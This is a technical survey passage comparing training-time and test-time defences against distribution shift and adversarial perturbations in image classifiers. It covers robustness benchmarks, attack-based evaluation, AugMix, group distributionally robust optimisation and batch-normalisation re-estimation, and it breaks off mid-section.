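# Comparing training-time and test-time defences against distribution shift in machine learning

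## Distribution shift and how robustness to it is measured

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine learning model was trained on and the data it is used on. A model trained to find tumours on tissue slides from three hospitals may be used at a fourth with a different scanner, and a road-sign recogniser trained on images from a dry region may be used in snow. Someone may also deliberately alter an image to make the model misclassify it. Accuracy often falls in such cases, sometimes steeply. Training-time defences try to limit the fall before the model is put into use, and test-time defences do so during use. To compare defences, researchers use two measures of robustness, which can rank the same pair of models in opposite orders.

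Take a classifier that sorts small colour photographs into ten classes, among them cats, dogs, ships and aeroplanes. Many experiments in this field use one like it, trained on CIFAR-10, a public set of 60,000 labelled images of 32 by 32 pixels. Write $f$ for the classifier, $x$ for a photograph and $y$ for its correct label. The training photographs come from a distribution $P$, which fixes how often each kind of photograph turns up with each label. A loss $\ell(f(x),y)$ scores each answer; the simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The expected risk is the average loss over everything $P$ can produce:

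$$R_P(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big].$$

With the 0-or-1 loss, this is the error rate. Nobody has all of $P$, so training lowers the average loss on a sample, and a test on fresh photographs estimates the average loss over all of $P$. The estimate is good as long as the training and test data are independent draws from the same distribution, which *Machine Learning Robustness* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2024) calls the closed-world assumption. In use, the photographs come from some other distribution $Q$, and the error rate that users notice is $R_Q(f)$.

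Theory is little help in predicting $R_Q$ from $R_P$, so researchers measure $R_Q$ instead. When the loss lies between 0 and 1, the two risks differ by at most the total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$, the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to any one event. For images that bound is nearly useless. Vepakomma explains why in the lecture notes *Robustness in train and test time*: photographs of dogs in a forest and of dogs on a road differ in so many pixels that the distance is huge, even though few of those pixels matter. In practice, the relationship between the two risks is more regular than the bound suggests. When researchers score many CIFAR-10 models on CIFAR-10.2, a separate test set for the same task, the new accuracies are a little lower than the old ones and fall near a straight line when plotted against them. Vepakomma offers a toy model of this line but no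 explanation that covers real networks.

### Three ways for the data to change

Under covariate shift, the inputs change while the rule that maps inputs to labels stays the same. Liang, He and Tan (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts*, write this as $P(x)\neq Q(x)$ with $P(y\mid x)=Q(y\mid x)$. For example, a foggy lens changes how a cat looks in an image, but the correct label is still "cat".

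Label shift changes how common the classes are ($P(y)\neq Q(y)$) but not what each class looks like ($P(x\mid y)=Q(x\mid y)$). Ships make up a tenth of the images in CIFAR-10, but they would appear in most photographs taken at a harbour. A classifier that tends to label ambiguous grey shapes as aeroplanes would therefore be wrong more often on the harbour photographs.

In a correlation shift, two attributes that usually occurred together in training no longer do so in the test data. For example, people photograph cats indoors more often than outdoors, so a classifier can do well in training by treating a sofa as evidence of a cat, but may then misclassify a cat on a lawn. *Making Computer Vision Models Robust and Adaptive* (Yeo, 2023) lists this among the common shifts as spurious correlations. A correlation shift can also be a covariate shift, because if the photograph alone determines the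 label, moving the cats outdoors leaves $P(y\mid x)$ unchanged. The separate name is still useful because it indicates the cause of the error.

Yeo also sorts shifts by their source, and this division matters more for choosing a defence. Real-world shifts, such as those caused by weather, a new camera or a new country, arise without regard to the model's weaknesses. In a worst-case shift, somebody chooses the change, within stated limits, to cause the model as many errors as possible.

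### Average risk and worst-case risk

A defence against real-world shift aims at a low $R_Q(f)$ for the $Q$ that actually occurs. Common conditions count for a lot in this average and rare ones for little. A defence against worst-case shift aims at a low value of

$$\sup_{Q\in\mathcal{U}} R_Q(f),$$

the largest risk over a permitted set $\mathcal{U}$ of distributions. No member of $\mathcal{U}$ is more likely than another. Only the worst one counts.

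The case for the second target is that an average can hide a disaster. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, point out that a model with low expected risk may do arbitrarily badly on any given input, which is no comfort where a single failure is unacceptable. The full worst case, the largest loss on any input that could ever occur, is out of reach, because finding it would mean searching all possible photographs and knowing the right label of each. They therefore put a local search in its place, around each photograph that the test set happens to contain:

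$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(f(x+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

Here $\delta$ is a change to the pixels and $\varepsilon$, the budget, is its maximum size. If the budget is small enough, the changed photograph still shows the same thing, so the original label remains correct.

The usual budget for CIFAR-10 is $8/255$ in the maximum norm ($\ell_\infty$). An image file stores each pixel as three brightness values (red, green and blue) between 0 and 255. An attacker can raise or lower each value by up to 8 steps, about 3% of the full range, which a viewer will hardly notice. The attacker's freedom comes from choosing a direction separately for each of the 3,072 values in a 32-by-32 image. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the usual budget is $4/255$. Another common rule, $\ell_2$, limits the Euclidean length of the whole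 change, to 0.5 for CIFAR-10. This limit is tighter by that measure, since moving all 3,072 values by the full $8/255$ gives a length of about 1.74.

### One formula for both

Distributionally robust optimisation is a branch of operations research that began with Herbert Scarf's work on stock-keeping in 1958. Its general problem, as Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, set it out, is to make the decision that does best under the worst distribution in a set. For a classifier it reads

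$$\min_f\ \sup_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big].$$

A worst-case risk is meaningless without the size of the set $\mathcal{U}$ it was computed over. If $\mathcal{U}$ contains a single distribution, the formula reduces to the ordinary average risk. If it contains a handful, such as one for each region of the world, the formula gives the risk in the region where the model does worst. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) notes that a large enough set contains distributions that put all their weight on one scenario. For the classifier, that scenario is the single photograph it handles worst, so any model that misclassifies even one photograph has a worst-case error rate of 100%.

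The pixel attack is also a case of the formula, though this is less obvious, since an attacker changes photographs and the formula speaks of distributions. The link is a distance called the $\infty$-Wasserstein distance. Picture a distribution as sand spread over the space of images. Two distributions lie within distance $\varepsilon$ if one can reshape the first pile into the second without carrying any grain farther than $\varepsilon$. Kuhn and colleagues prove, under mild conditions, that the largest risk over all distributions within $\varepsilon$ of $P$ equals the average loss when an attacker moves every input to its worst point within $\varepsilon$. The argument is short:

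- No distribution in the set can do more damage than the attacker, because each grain has moved at most $\varepsilon$ and so causes at most the largest loss within that radius.
- The attacker's own choices, taken together, form a distribution in the set, so the set contains one that does exactly that much damage.

For classifiers, the set must also be restricted to distributions that change the images but not their labels. Otherwise, the worst distribution would simply be one with the wrong labels. *Adversarial flows* (2024) builds this restriction into the distance.

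### Tests of average accuracy

The best-known tests of the first kind are ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C, which consist of ordinary test photographs corrupted by software. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced both. They use 15 corruptions, each at five severities, in four families: noise, blur, weather (snow, frost, fog, brightness) and digital faults such as pixelation and JPEG compression. The corruptions are the same for every model, and the rules discourage training on them. Many leaderboards report plain accuracy averaged over all 75 combinations. The original score, the mean corruption error, divides a model's errors on each corruption by those of AlexNet, an old network, before averaging, so that hard corruptions do not dominate the result.

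A better score can reflect higher accuracy on clean photographs rather than greater robustness. ResNet-50, a later network, scores 76.7 against AlexNet's 100, but its error on clean photographs is also far lower, at 23.9% against 43.5%. When Hendrycks and Dietterich counted only the errors that corruption adds, they found almost no improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50. Ben Braiek and Khomh describe a related correction for natural shifts, called effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy on the shifted data minus what the trend among other models would predict from its clean accuracy.

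Software-generated fog only approximates real fog, whereas the WILDS benchmark (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), assembled with specialists from the relevant fields, uses naturally occurring shifts. Its ten datasets include 455,954 tissue-slide images from five hospitals and 203,029 wildlife photographs from 323 automatic cameras, along with satellite images, product reviews and program code. When a model is tested on hospitals or cameras it has not seen, the score is usually an average. When the same groups appear in training and test data in different proportions, the score is usually accuracy on the worst group. This choice can change how robust a model appears. One satellite-image model was 55.3% accurate in the Americas but only 32.8% in Africa. Koh and colleagues included only datasets on which accuracy clearly dropped and excluded several on which it did not, so WILDS cannot be used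 to estimate how often real-world shift does harm.

ImageNet-V2 is a new set of photographs collected using ImageNet's original procedure, while ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R contain drawings and other renditions. Waterbirds and the Backgrounds Challenge change the background, so they directly test correlation shift. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs selected because a standard network misclassified them, which makes it partly a worst-case test.

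### Tests of worst-case accuracy

The second kind of test measures robust accuracy, the share of test photographs that the model classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation. Testers search for a perturbation that makes the model misclassify a photograph, most often using projected gradient descent. This attack computes how the loss changes with each pixel value, moves all the values slightly in the direction that raises the loss, returns any value outside the permitted range to the nearest limit, and repeats.

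*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in turn. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that set their own step size. The third searches for the smallest change to an image that changes the model's prediction. The fourth uses no gradients and only queries the model, up to 5,000 times per image. Each attack runs on the images for which the earlier attacks failed, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail.

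*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public leaderboard that ranks models by this procedure. It excludes classifiers that have no usable gradients, give randomised answers or run an optimisation while classifying, because no standard attack tests them reliably. The last two rules exclude many test-time defences. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined the 98 models on RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 list, which were published between 2018 and 2024. On average, they classify 87.5% of photographs correctly when clean and 53.4% under attack. The most robust model reaches 93.6% and 75.3% respectively. The best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5% on clean photographs.

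### A model that wins one test and loses the other

A hypothetical example with two classes, cat and dog, instead of ten shows how the two scores can differ. Each model adds up pixel values with weights $w_i$ and classifies the image by the sign of the total. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the total by $\sum_i w_i\delta_i$. If random noise moves each value up or down by $8/255$, the changes mostly cancel out, and their typical effect on the total is $\tfrac{8}{255}\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$. An attacker with the same limit per pixel can choose every change to push the total towards the wrong class, shifting it by $\tfrac{8}{255}\sum_i |w_i|$.

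Model A uses all 3,072 values, each with a weight of $+1$ or $-1$. It classifies 90 of 100 photographs correctly, each with a margin (the distance of the weighted total from zero) of 50. Model B uses 48 values, with weights of the same size. It classifies 80 photographs correctly, 60 with a margin of 3 and 20 with a margin of 1.

| | Typical effect of noise | Effect of attack | Accuracy under noise | Robust accuracy |
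|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.7 | 96 | 90% | 0% |
| Model B | 0.2 | 1.5 | 80% | 60% |

Noise almost never changes either model's answers, so A scores ten points higher under noise. The attack changes every correct answer A gives, but only the 20 narrow ones B gives. Real networks are not linear, but they show the same difference between noise and attack. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) cites proofs that a network can withstand random noise and still be vulnerable to attack. High robust accuracy does not establish robustness to corruptions either. Heavy fog changes pixels by far more than $8/255$, so it lies outside the set that the attack searches.

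### Why measured robust accuracy can only overstate the truth

For a linear model, the worst-case perturbation can be calculated exactly. For neural networks this calculation is intractable in general, and Croce and colleagues note that it is NP-hard even with a single layer. Testers therefore rely on attacks, which search for a perturbation that changes the model's answer. Finding one proves that the model is not robust on that photograph, but a failed search may mean either that no such perturbation exists or that the attack missed it. Testers count the photograph as robust in both cases, so the measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value for the photographs tested.

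Testing with a weak attack overestimates a model's adversarial accuracy, and using more images does not correct this bias. Accuracy under corruption has no such bias, because its sampling error can go in either direction and shrinks as more images are tested. Uesato and colleagues call the gap between a model's true adversarial risk and the risk measured with a given attack the model's obscurity to that attack. They showed that this gap can be large by using a gradient-free search to cut the accuracy of one CIFAR-10 defence from 75% to under 10%, and that of an ImageNet defence from 75% to zero.

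Croce and Hein describe a CIFAR-10 model whose robust accuracy was overestimated because the attack used to test it failed. The model's class scores were so extreme that its probability for the right class rounded to 1. The gradient then rounded to zero for almost every pixel, which left projected gradient descent with no direction to follow. Dividing all the scores by a constant made the attack work and lowered the measured robust accuracy, even though this changes none of the model's predictions and so leaves its true robust accuracy the same. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers for all but two, and for 13 models the drop exceeded ten percentage points.

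Adding attacks tightens the upper bound on robust accuracy if a photograph counts as correct only when the model classifies it correctly under every attack. DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark, lost this benefit by averaging accuracy over several attacks. Certificates, which are mathematical proofs that no permitted perturbation changes the model's answer for a given photograph, give a lower bound. This bound is often far below the true robust accuracy, especially for a model that wasn't trained for certification.

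## What makes a defence training-time or test-time

A robustness score measures a whole system, so it does not show whether the robustness came from training or from something the system does when it receives a photograph. Yeo distinguishes anticipating shifts from adapting to them as they occur. In this sense, a training-time mechanism builds assumptions about likely shifts into a model whose weights then stay frozen, while a test-time mechanism updates the model using a signal computed from the incoming data. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, study deliberate attacks and distinguish static from adaptive defences. A static defence changes neither the input nor the parameters when it computes an answer, while an adaptive one changes either of them for each test input, usually by running an optimisation.

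The two definitions differ on input purification, which alters a test photograph to remove a suspected perturbation and then passes it to an ordinary classifier. The classifier's weights never change, so purification is a training-time defence under the frozen-weights rule. Croce and colleagues treat it as a standard example of an adaptive test-time defence. The disagreement arises because "training-time" and "test-time" each combine three properties that usually, but not always, occur together: when the computation happens, which data the defence uses, and whether the defender commits to the defence before or after somebody chooses the test input.

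### Computation, data and the order of moves

Adversarial training trains a model on inputs perturbed to maximise its current loss. All the extra computation happens before deployment, so classifying a photograph afterwards takes no more computation than with any other network of the same size. Purification and adaptation add computation for each input as it arrives. Croce and colleagues measured nine such defences and found that they took between 2 and 518 times as long to run as the underlying model.

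Methods can also be grouped by what data they use and when. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (Xiao and Snoek, 2024) compares four settings. Domain generalisation uses only the original training data. Domain adaptation also uses examples from the new distribution, typically unlabelled, during training. In source-free domain adaptation, the trained model learns from the entire unlabelled test set before it is used, without access to the original training data. Test-time adaptation has no access to test data until they arrive for classification. The boundaries are not settled, since Liang and colleagues count the source-free setting as a kind of test-time adaptation, whereas Xiao and Snoek treat it as a separate but related setting.

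A defence can finish training before it makes any predictions and still learn from the test data. *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compares its own method with one that trains on labelled photographs together with the whole unlabelled test set. That second method completes its training before it classifies any of the test photographs, and the model stays fixed afterwards.

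The order of moves matters mainly when there is an attacker. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) notes that the defender has a significant advantage if the attacker must go first. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) points out that the defender can then simply train on the attacks or design a filter for them. White-box access, where the attacker knows the whole defence, implies that the defender goes first. *Fighting Gradients with Gradients* (2021) introduced a defence called dent, which adjusts both the model and the input to make the prediction more confident, and argued that such a defence has a "last move advantage" over static ones. Dent does run last, but a white-box attacker knows beforehand how it will run, so the defender's last move is only the output of a procedure chosen earlier. The value of that move depends on whether the procedure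 uses anything the attacker could not foresee.

Defences are usually labelled by when their computation happens. A training-time defence is complete before deployment and leaves a fixed model in use, while a test-time defence acts during deployment on the input, the model or the amount of computation. The source of the data does not determine the label. In periodic retraining, for example, a company may collect a month of difficult photographs while its model is in use, then train a replacement on them. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) attributes the resulting gain to training, because the model in service does not improve until the replacement arrives.

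### Kinds of test-time defence

Test-time defences differ in what they change. Purification changes the input. Test-time adaptation changes parameters, from a few that rescale signals inside the network to all of its weights. A defence can also correct the activations, the values that pass from layer to layer, without changing the input or the parameters. One of the nine defences that Croce and colleagues examined adds an offset to each layer's output and optimises those offsets afresh for every photograph. A system may also change only how much it computes, for example by producing several answers and choosing among them. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) separates this last kind from adaptation because it modifies no parameters.

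Activations differ from one input to the next in every neural network, so Niu and colleagues exclude values that change only as part of ordinary inference from their definition of an update. They count a change as an update only when feedback from test data modifies something the deployed system can write to and then uses, such as parameters or a memory.

The amount of test data behind each answer is a separate matter. Write $\theta_0$ for the parameters of the base model, $x_t$ for the input or batch that arrives at step $t$, and $A$ for the update rule. Episodic adaptation starts from the base model every time, and online adaptation starts from wherever the previous update ended:

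$$\text{episodic: }\ \theta_t=A(\theta_0,x_t)\qquad\qquad \text{online: }\ \theta_t=A(\theta_{t-1},x_t).$$

In both cases the system classifies $x_t$ with $\theta_t$. The standard version of Sun and colleagues' method discards its changes after each photograph, while the online version keeps them, on the assumption that the shift stays the same or changes smoothly. Niu and colleagues point out that how much data goes into an update and how long the update lasts are independent choices. For example, a method that learns from batches of 200 photographs can reset after each batch or never reset at all.

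A transductive defence learns from the same batch of test inputs it must classify. Given a batch $B$, it computes $A(\theta_0,B)$ or $A(\theta_{t-1},B)$ and only then labels the members of $B$, so the label for one input can depend on the others in the batch. Xiao and Snoek trace the idea to Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of statistical learning theory, who advised against solving a more general problem as a step towards the one at hand. Liang and colleagues, however, use the term for methods that process the whole test set before making predictions.

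Test-time defences also differ in how much preparation they need. Xiao and Snoek distinguish methods that work on any finished model, methods that alter training (for example, by adding a second task or a generative model of the training images), and methods that also alter the training data to simulate shifts in advance. The preparation required limits who can use a defence, because someone who downloads a finished model can apply only the first kind without training anything. Methods of the third kind usually need training data from several distributions.

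### The fixed-function argument

It is tempting to think that a defence which adapts to each photograph must know more about the shift than a static model does. For a large class of test-time defences this is false. The argument has four premises:

1. Before deployment, the defender settles the base model, any auxiliary networks and the update rule, including the number of steps.
2. The defence is deterministic, so the same computation always gives the same result.
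3. It handles each input alone.
4. It keeps no state, so after each answer everything returns to its starting point.

Under these premises the answer to a photograph $x$ depends on $x$ and on nothing else that varies. If $f_\theta$ is the classifier with parameters $\theta$, the defended system computes

$$F(x)=f_{A(\theta_0,x)}(x).$$

$F$ is an ordinary function from photographs to labels, and the defender has fixed it completely before the first test input arrives. The parameters change during the computation, but the mapping from photographs to labels does not. The same is true of a purifier, except that it changes the photograph instead of the parameters.

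One consequence concerns information. Let $S$ stand for the unknown shift, and let $I$ be mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The adapted parameters are computed from $x$, so adding them to $x$ reveals nothing more about the shift:

$$I\big(S;\,x,\,A(\theta_0,x)\big)=I(S;\,x).$$

Sun and colleagues motivate their method by observing that a single unlabelled test input gives a hint about the distribution it came from. The base model receives the same input, so adaptation can only make better use of the information in it.

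An attacker with white-box access can compute $F$ and look for a perturbation $\delta$ that maximises $\ell(F(x+\delta),y)$, which is the same problem as attacking a static model. The search may take more computation and the gradients may be harder to obtain, but the defender, despite acting last, has no information that the attacker lacks.

A gain is therefore possible only if the defence breaks premise 2, 3 or 4, or if $F$ is a better function than the base model. The five possible sources of a gain are other test inputs, retained state, private randomness, extra knowledge and extra computation.

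A batch of test inputs can reveal a shift that can't be detected from a single input. Suppose the average brightness of photographs varies from scene to scene with a standard deviation of 30 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, and a new camera darkens everything by 15 steps. One dark photograph could easily be of a dark scene. But the mean over 100 unrelated photographs has a standard error of only 3 steps, so a 15-step drop stands out clearly. Using the batch also lets an attacker who controls some of its inputs influence the answers for the rest.

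Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, gives a simple example of a defence that depends on retained state. A deterministic CIFAR-10 classifier has a 2% error rate, and an attacker may submit 10,000 images. The attacker submits ordinary test photographs until one is misclassified, which takes about 50 attempts, and then resubmits that photograph for a total error rate of 99.51%. Training for robustness to perturbations does not help, since the attacker needs only one mistake on an ordinary photograph. A classifier that stores every input and refuses to answer repeats keeps the error rate at 2% or less. No fixed function can do this, because the response to the same photograph has to change. As Goodfellow says, the defence is a toy. An attacker with a copy of the model can find 10,000 different mistakes offline and submit each one once, and a spam filter built this way would not classify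 a legitimate email sent to two people.

Private randomness gives a defence limited protection. An attacker with white-box access cannot predict later random draws, and so cannot compute the defence's exact answer, but can simulate many draws and attack the average. Goodfellow notes that randomness alone does not stop the repetition attack either, because if the model's most probable label for some photograph is wrong, repeating that photograph causes errors at least half the time. When Croce and colleagues fixed the random seed of one purification defence to isolate the effect of randomness, robust accuracy fell from 58.4% to 56.4%, both below the 59.4% of the base model alone.

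Extra knowledge means anything the base model lacks, such as a generative model of clean photographs or a separate image collection. It can make $F$ better than the base model even when all four premises hold. But it contains no information about the particular shift, and the defender could in principle have used it in training instead.

A defence can also lack all five sources of gain in any useful form. The "anti-adversary" defence, another of the nine, takes two gradient steps that change the photograph to raise the classifier's confidence in whatever label it already predicts. Apart from rare numerical effects, this cannot change the label, so $F$ gives the same answers as the base model. Its inventors had nevertheless reported 79.2% robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues used an attack that needs only the predicted label and measured 66.6% both with and without the defence. The apparent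 gain came from attacks that rely on confidence scores, which the defence had pushed close to their maximum almost everywhere. The defence also made answers take eight times as long, so extra computation does not guarantee a gain.

### Whether computation alone can help

An obvious objection is that the same argument would make running a longer program pointless, which nobody believes, since every deterministic program that starts afresh on each input is a fixed function. In an appendix, Sun and colleagues call a decision boundary fixed if one setting of the parameters produces the right output for every input, and variable if the setting may depend on the input. They concede that in a large enough class of models every variable boundary is also a fixed one.

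They reply first that a class large enough to contain every possible mapping is useless for learning, because no finite training set would let a model in it generalise. Their second reply is that adaptation does its extra work only for the inputs that actually turn up. There are about $10^{7398}$ possible CIFAR-10 images, so nobody could tabulate $F$ in advance, even though it is already determined. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, about 80% of test images had a low enough loss on the auxiliary task that the system could skip the update without much effect on accuracy.

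These replies are right, and they are why computation is one of the five sources. A network of limited size may be unable to represent $F$ in a single pass, while ten gradient steps can compute it. Together, those steps amount to a much deeper network that reuses its weights. The gain then comes from capacity, so the natural comparison is with a static model allowed the same computation per input. Some of the work can also be done before deployment. Yeo trained a controller network to produce the updates that an optimiser would otherwise search for, which made adaptation orders of magnitude faster. The fixed-function argument rules out one explanation of a gain, that a defence working on single inputs has learned something about the shift that the input did not already contain.

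### Hard cases

Several common methods have some features of each kind of defence.

| Method | Extra computation per input | Uses more than the current input | Fixed function of the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test-time augmentation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ensemble of frozen models | Yes | No | Yes |
| Randomised smoothing | Yes | No | Yes, apart from sampling error |
| Auxiliary task, no updates in use | No | No | Yes |
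| Auxiliary task, episodic updates on single inputs | Yes | No | Yes, if deterministic |
| Auxiliary task, online updates | Yes | Yes | No |
| Longer reasoning by a language model | Yes | Only with tools or memory | Yes, if deterministic and without tools or memory |

Fixed test-time augmentation classifies several altered copies of a photograph, such as ten standard crops, and averages the results. It is a test-time defence because it acts during deployment, but Croce and colleagues call it non-adaptive in the slides for their study because it alters every input in the same way. Together, the model and the averaging rule form a static model that, with ten crops, takes ten times as much computation to run.

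An ensemble combines the predictions of several trained models. Yeo reasonably classes ensembles as training-time mechanisms, because their weights stay frozen and their robustness comes from training models that make different mistakes. They still multiply the computation needed for each prediction, unless the developer averages the models' weights into a single network. Yeo's ensemble gives more weight to the members that are least uncertain about the current image, so even a frozen system can respond to its input. *Dynamic Duos for Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) uses two models. A frozen pair would be a training-time defence, but this method is a test-time one because it adapts the models on test data and shifts weight towards whichever remains more stable.

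Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of the input and returns the most common label, which makes it possible to prove that small perturbations cannot change the answer. The label that would win with unlimited copies is a fixed function of the input, and the random draws only estimate it. Goodfellow therefore groups smoothing with adversarial training, among the defences that are meant to find a fixed decision boundary. Smoothing is a test-time method in terms of computation, but the order of moves, which matters more to an attacker, places it with the static defences.

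A model trained on an auxiliary task for later adaptation can serve as either a training-time or a test-time defence with the same weights. Sun and colleagues jointly train a network to recognise objects and to predict how far an image has been rotated. The network is a training-time defence if its weights then stay fixed, and a test-time defence if it is trained further on the rotation task using test photographs. Isolating the effect of the test-time updates therefore requires a comparison with the jointly trained network, which Sun and colleagues included. On ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, joint training alone cut the error rate from 8.9% to 8.1%, and the test-time updates cut it by a further 0.2 points.

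A language model that reasons for longer writes more intermediate text before it answers. Its parameters stay the same, and the intermediate text has no lasting effect once the answer is finished. Longer reasoning is therefore a test-time defence that relies on computation alone, although the ability to use that computation well comes from training. The classification changes when the system uses more than computation. A search tool adds knowledge, a memory that persists between conversations adds retained state, and sampling several answers adds randomness that the attacker cannot predict.

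## Defences against real-world shift

A training-time defence can learn from correct labels, but its designer has to guess what conditions the model will meet. A test-time defence receives inputs from those conditions but has no labels, so it needs some other evidence that a change improves the model. Each method below relies on an assumption about the shift to make up for one of these missing pieces of information, and tends to fail when the assumption is false.

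### Data augmentation

Data augmentation means training on altered copies of the training images while keeping the original labels. The obvious version is to add the corruptions one expects to meet, but networks trained on one type of noise or blur often stay weak against other types. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, aimed for variety instead. Their method makes an altered copy in four steps:

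1. Pick one to three operations at random, such as rotating, shifting or posterising (reducing the number of colour levels), and apply them to the image in sequence.
2. Do this three times, starting from the original image each time.
3. Average the three results pixel by pixel, with random weights that sum to 1.
4. Average that mixture with the original image, again with a random weight.

Long sequences of operations soon make an image unrecognisable. Averaging allows plenty of variety while keeping the copy close to the original.

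AugMix makes two such copies of every training image. Write $p$, $p'$ and $p''$ for the class probabilities that the model assigns to the original and to the two copies. Training then minimises

$$\ell(p,y)+\lambda\,\tfrac13\big(\mathrm{KL}[p\,\|\,M]+\mathrm{KL}[p'\,\|\,M]+\mathrm{KL}[p''\,\|\,M]\big),\qquad M=\tfrac13(p+p'+p'').$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, so the second term is zero only when the model gives all three images the same probabilities. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term. Training updates all the model's parameters, which then stay fixed.

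AugMix cut the average error rate of four kinds of network on CIFAR-10-C from 29.0% to 12.5% and left their error on clean photographs almost unchanged. Most of the gain came from greater variety in the training images. In one network, applying a single random sequence of operations to each image cut the error from 26.9% to 17.0%, mixing several sequences cut it to 13.1%, and adding the agreement term lowered it to 11.2%. On ImageNet-C, AugMix reduced the mean corruption error from 80.6 to 68.4.

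The method assumes that the alterations leave the label correct and that a model trained to resist them will also resist other changes. Whether the first assumption holds depends on the task, since swapping an image's colours can make one species of bird look like another. The experiments tested the second assumption fairly, because Hendrycks and colleagues excluded every alteration that resembled a test corruption, including changes of brightness and contrast.

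### Broader pretraining data

Developers can also collect more varied images instead of altering existing ones. They first train the network on a very large, loosely labelled collection and then continue training on the labelled task. Both stages update all the parameters, and the loss for the task stays the same.

Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, compared two copies of ResNeXt-101, a large network. The copy trained only on ImageNet's 1.2 million images had a mean corruption error of 66.6. The copy pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images had an error of 51.7, without any measure aimed at corruptions. The effect was larger on the hard photographs of ImageNet-A, where Zhang, Levine and Finn (2021), in *MEMO*, report that pretraining on billions of Instagram images cut ResNeXt-101's error from 90.0%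 to 54.9%.

In *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020) attribute the robustness of a model pretrained on 300 million images to the many blurred, dark and badly compressed photographs that such a large collection probably contains. If they are right, broader pretraining works mainly by shrinking the shift, moving the training distribution $P$ towards the distribution $Q$ of the data the model receives in use. It would then help much less with conditions that are rare in internet photographs, such as the colours produced by a new slide scanner.

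### Group distributionally robust optimisation

More data may not remove a misleading correlation, because the new data can contain the same one. Group distributionally robust optimisation deals with correlations that the developer already knows about. The developer divides the training data into $m$ groups and minimises the loss on whichever group currently has the highest loss:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{g\in\{1,\dots,m\}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big].$$

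This is the general worst-case formula with the permitted set limited to mixtures of the groups. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so it never exceeds the largest one, and checking each group is enough to find the worst case. Training updates all the parameters. The method requires a group label for every training example, but not for the inputs it later classifies.

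In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) tested the method on Waterbirds, which has four groups: waterbirds and landbirds, each on water and on land. Only 56 of its 4,795 training photographs show a waterbird on land. An ordinary network classified 97.3% of test photographs correctly but only 60.0% in its worst group. On CelebA, celebrity portraits in which few of the blond people are men, a network trained to recognise hair colour scored 94.8% on average and 41.1% in its worst group.

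On CelebA, switching to the new objective initially left worst-group accuracy at 41.1%. A large network can fit every training photograph, including the rare ones, so the training loss is close to zero in every group and minimising the largest group loss has almost no further effect. The errors appear only on new photographs. Sagawa and colleagues therefore prevented a perfect fit to the training data, either by penalising large weights a thousand or more times more strongly than usual or by stopping training early. With early stopping, worst-group accuracy rose to 86.0% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA.

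The fairer baseline is ordinary training run to the end, which scores 60.0% and 41.1% on the worst groups. Compared with that, the method gains 26 and 47 points on those groups and loses three or four points of average accuracy. The gains look much larger against ordinary training stopped equally early, which scores only 6.7% and 25.0%. They depend on somebody having chosen the right groups and labelled the training data accordingly. The method minimises the worst loss over those groups only, so its objective doesn't include a background that belongs to none of them.

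### Re-estimating batch-normalisation statistics

The simplest test-time method changes only the averages that a network uses to rescale its internal signals. Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers. Each channel of such a layer responds to one kind of pattern, and the layer converts the channel's raw value $z$ into

$$z'=\gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta.$$

The mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ are used to bring the values to a standard range, and the network learns the scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$. During training, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are computed from the current batch of images. After training, the network normally uses stored values of $\mu$ and $\sigma$ that summarise the training set. If a new camera darkens every image, these stored values are wrong for the new images, and later layers receive signals outside the range they were trained on.

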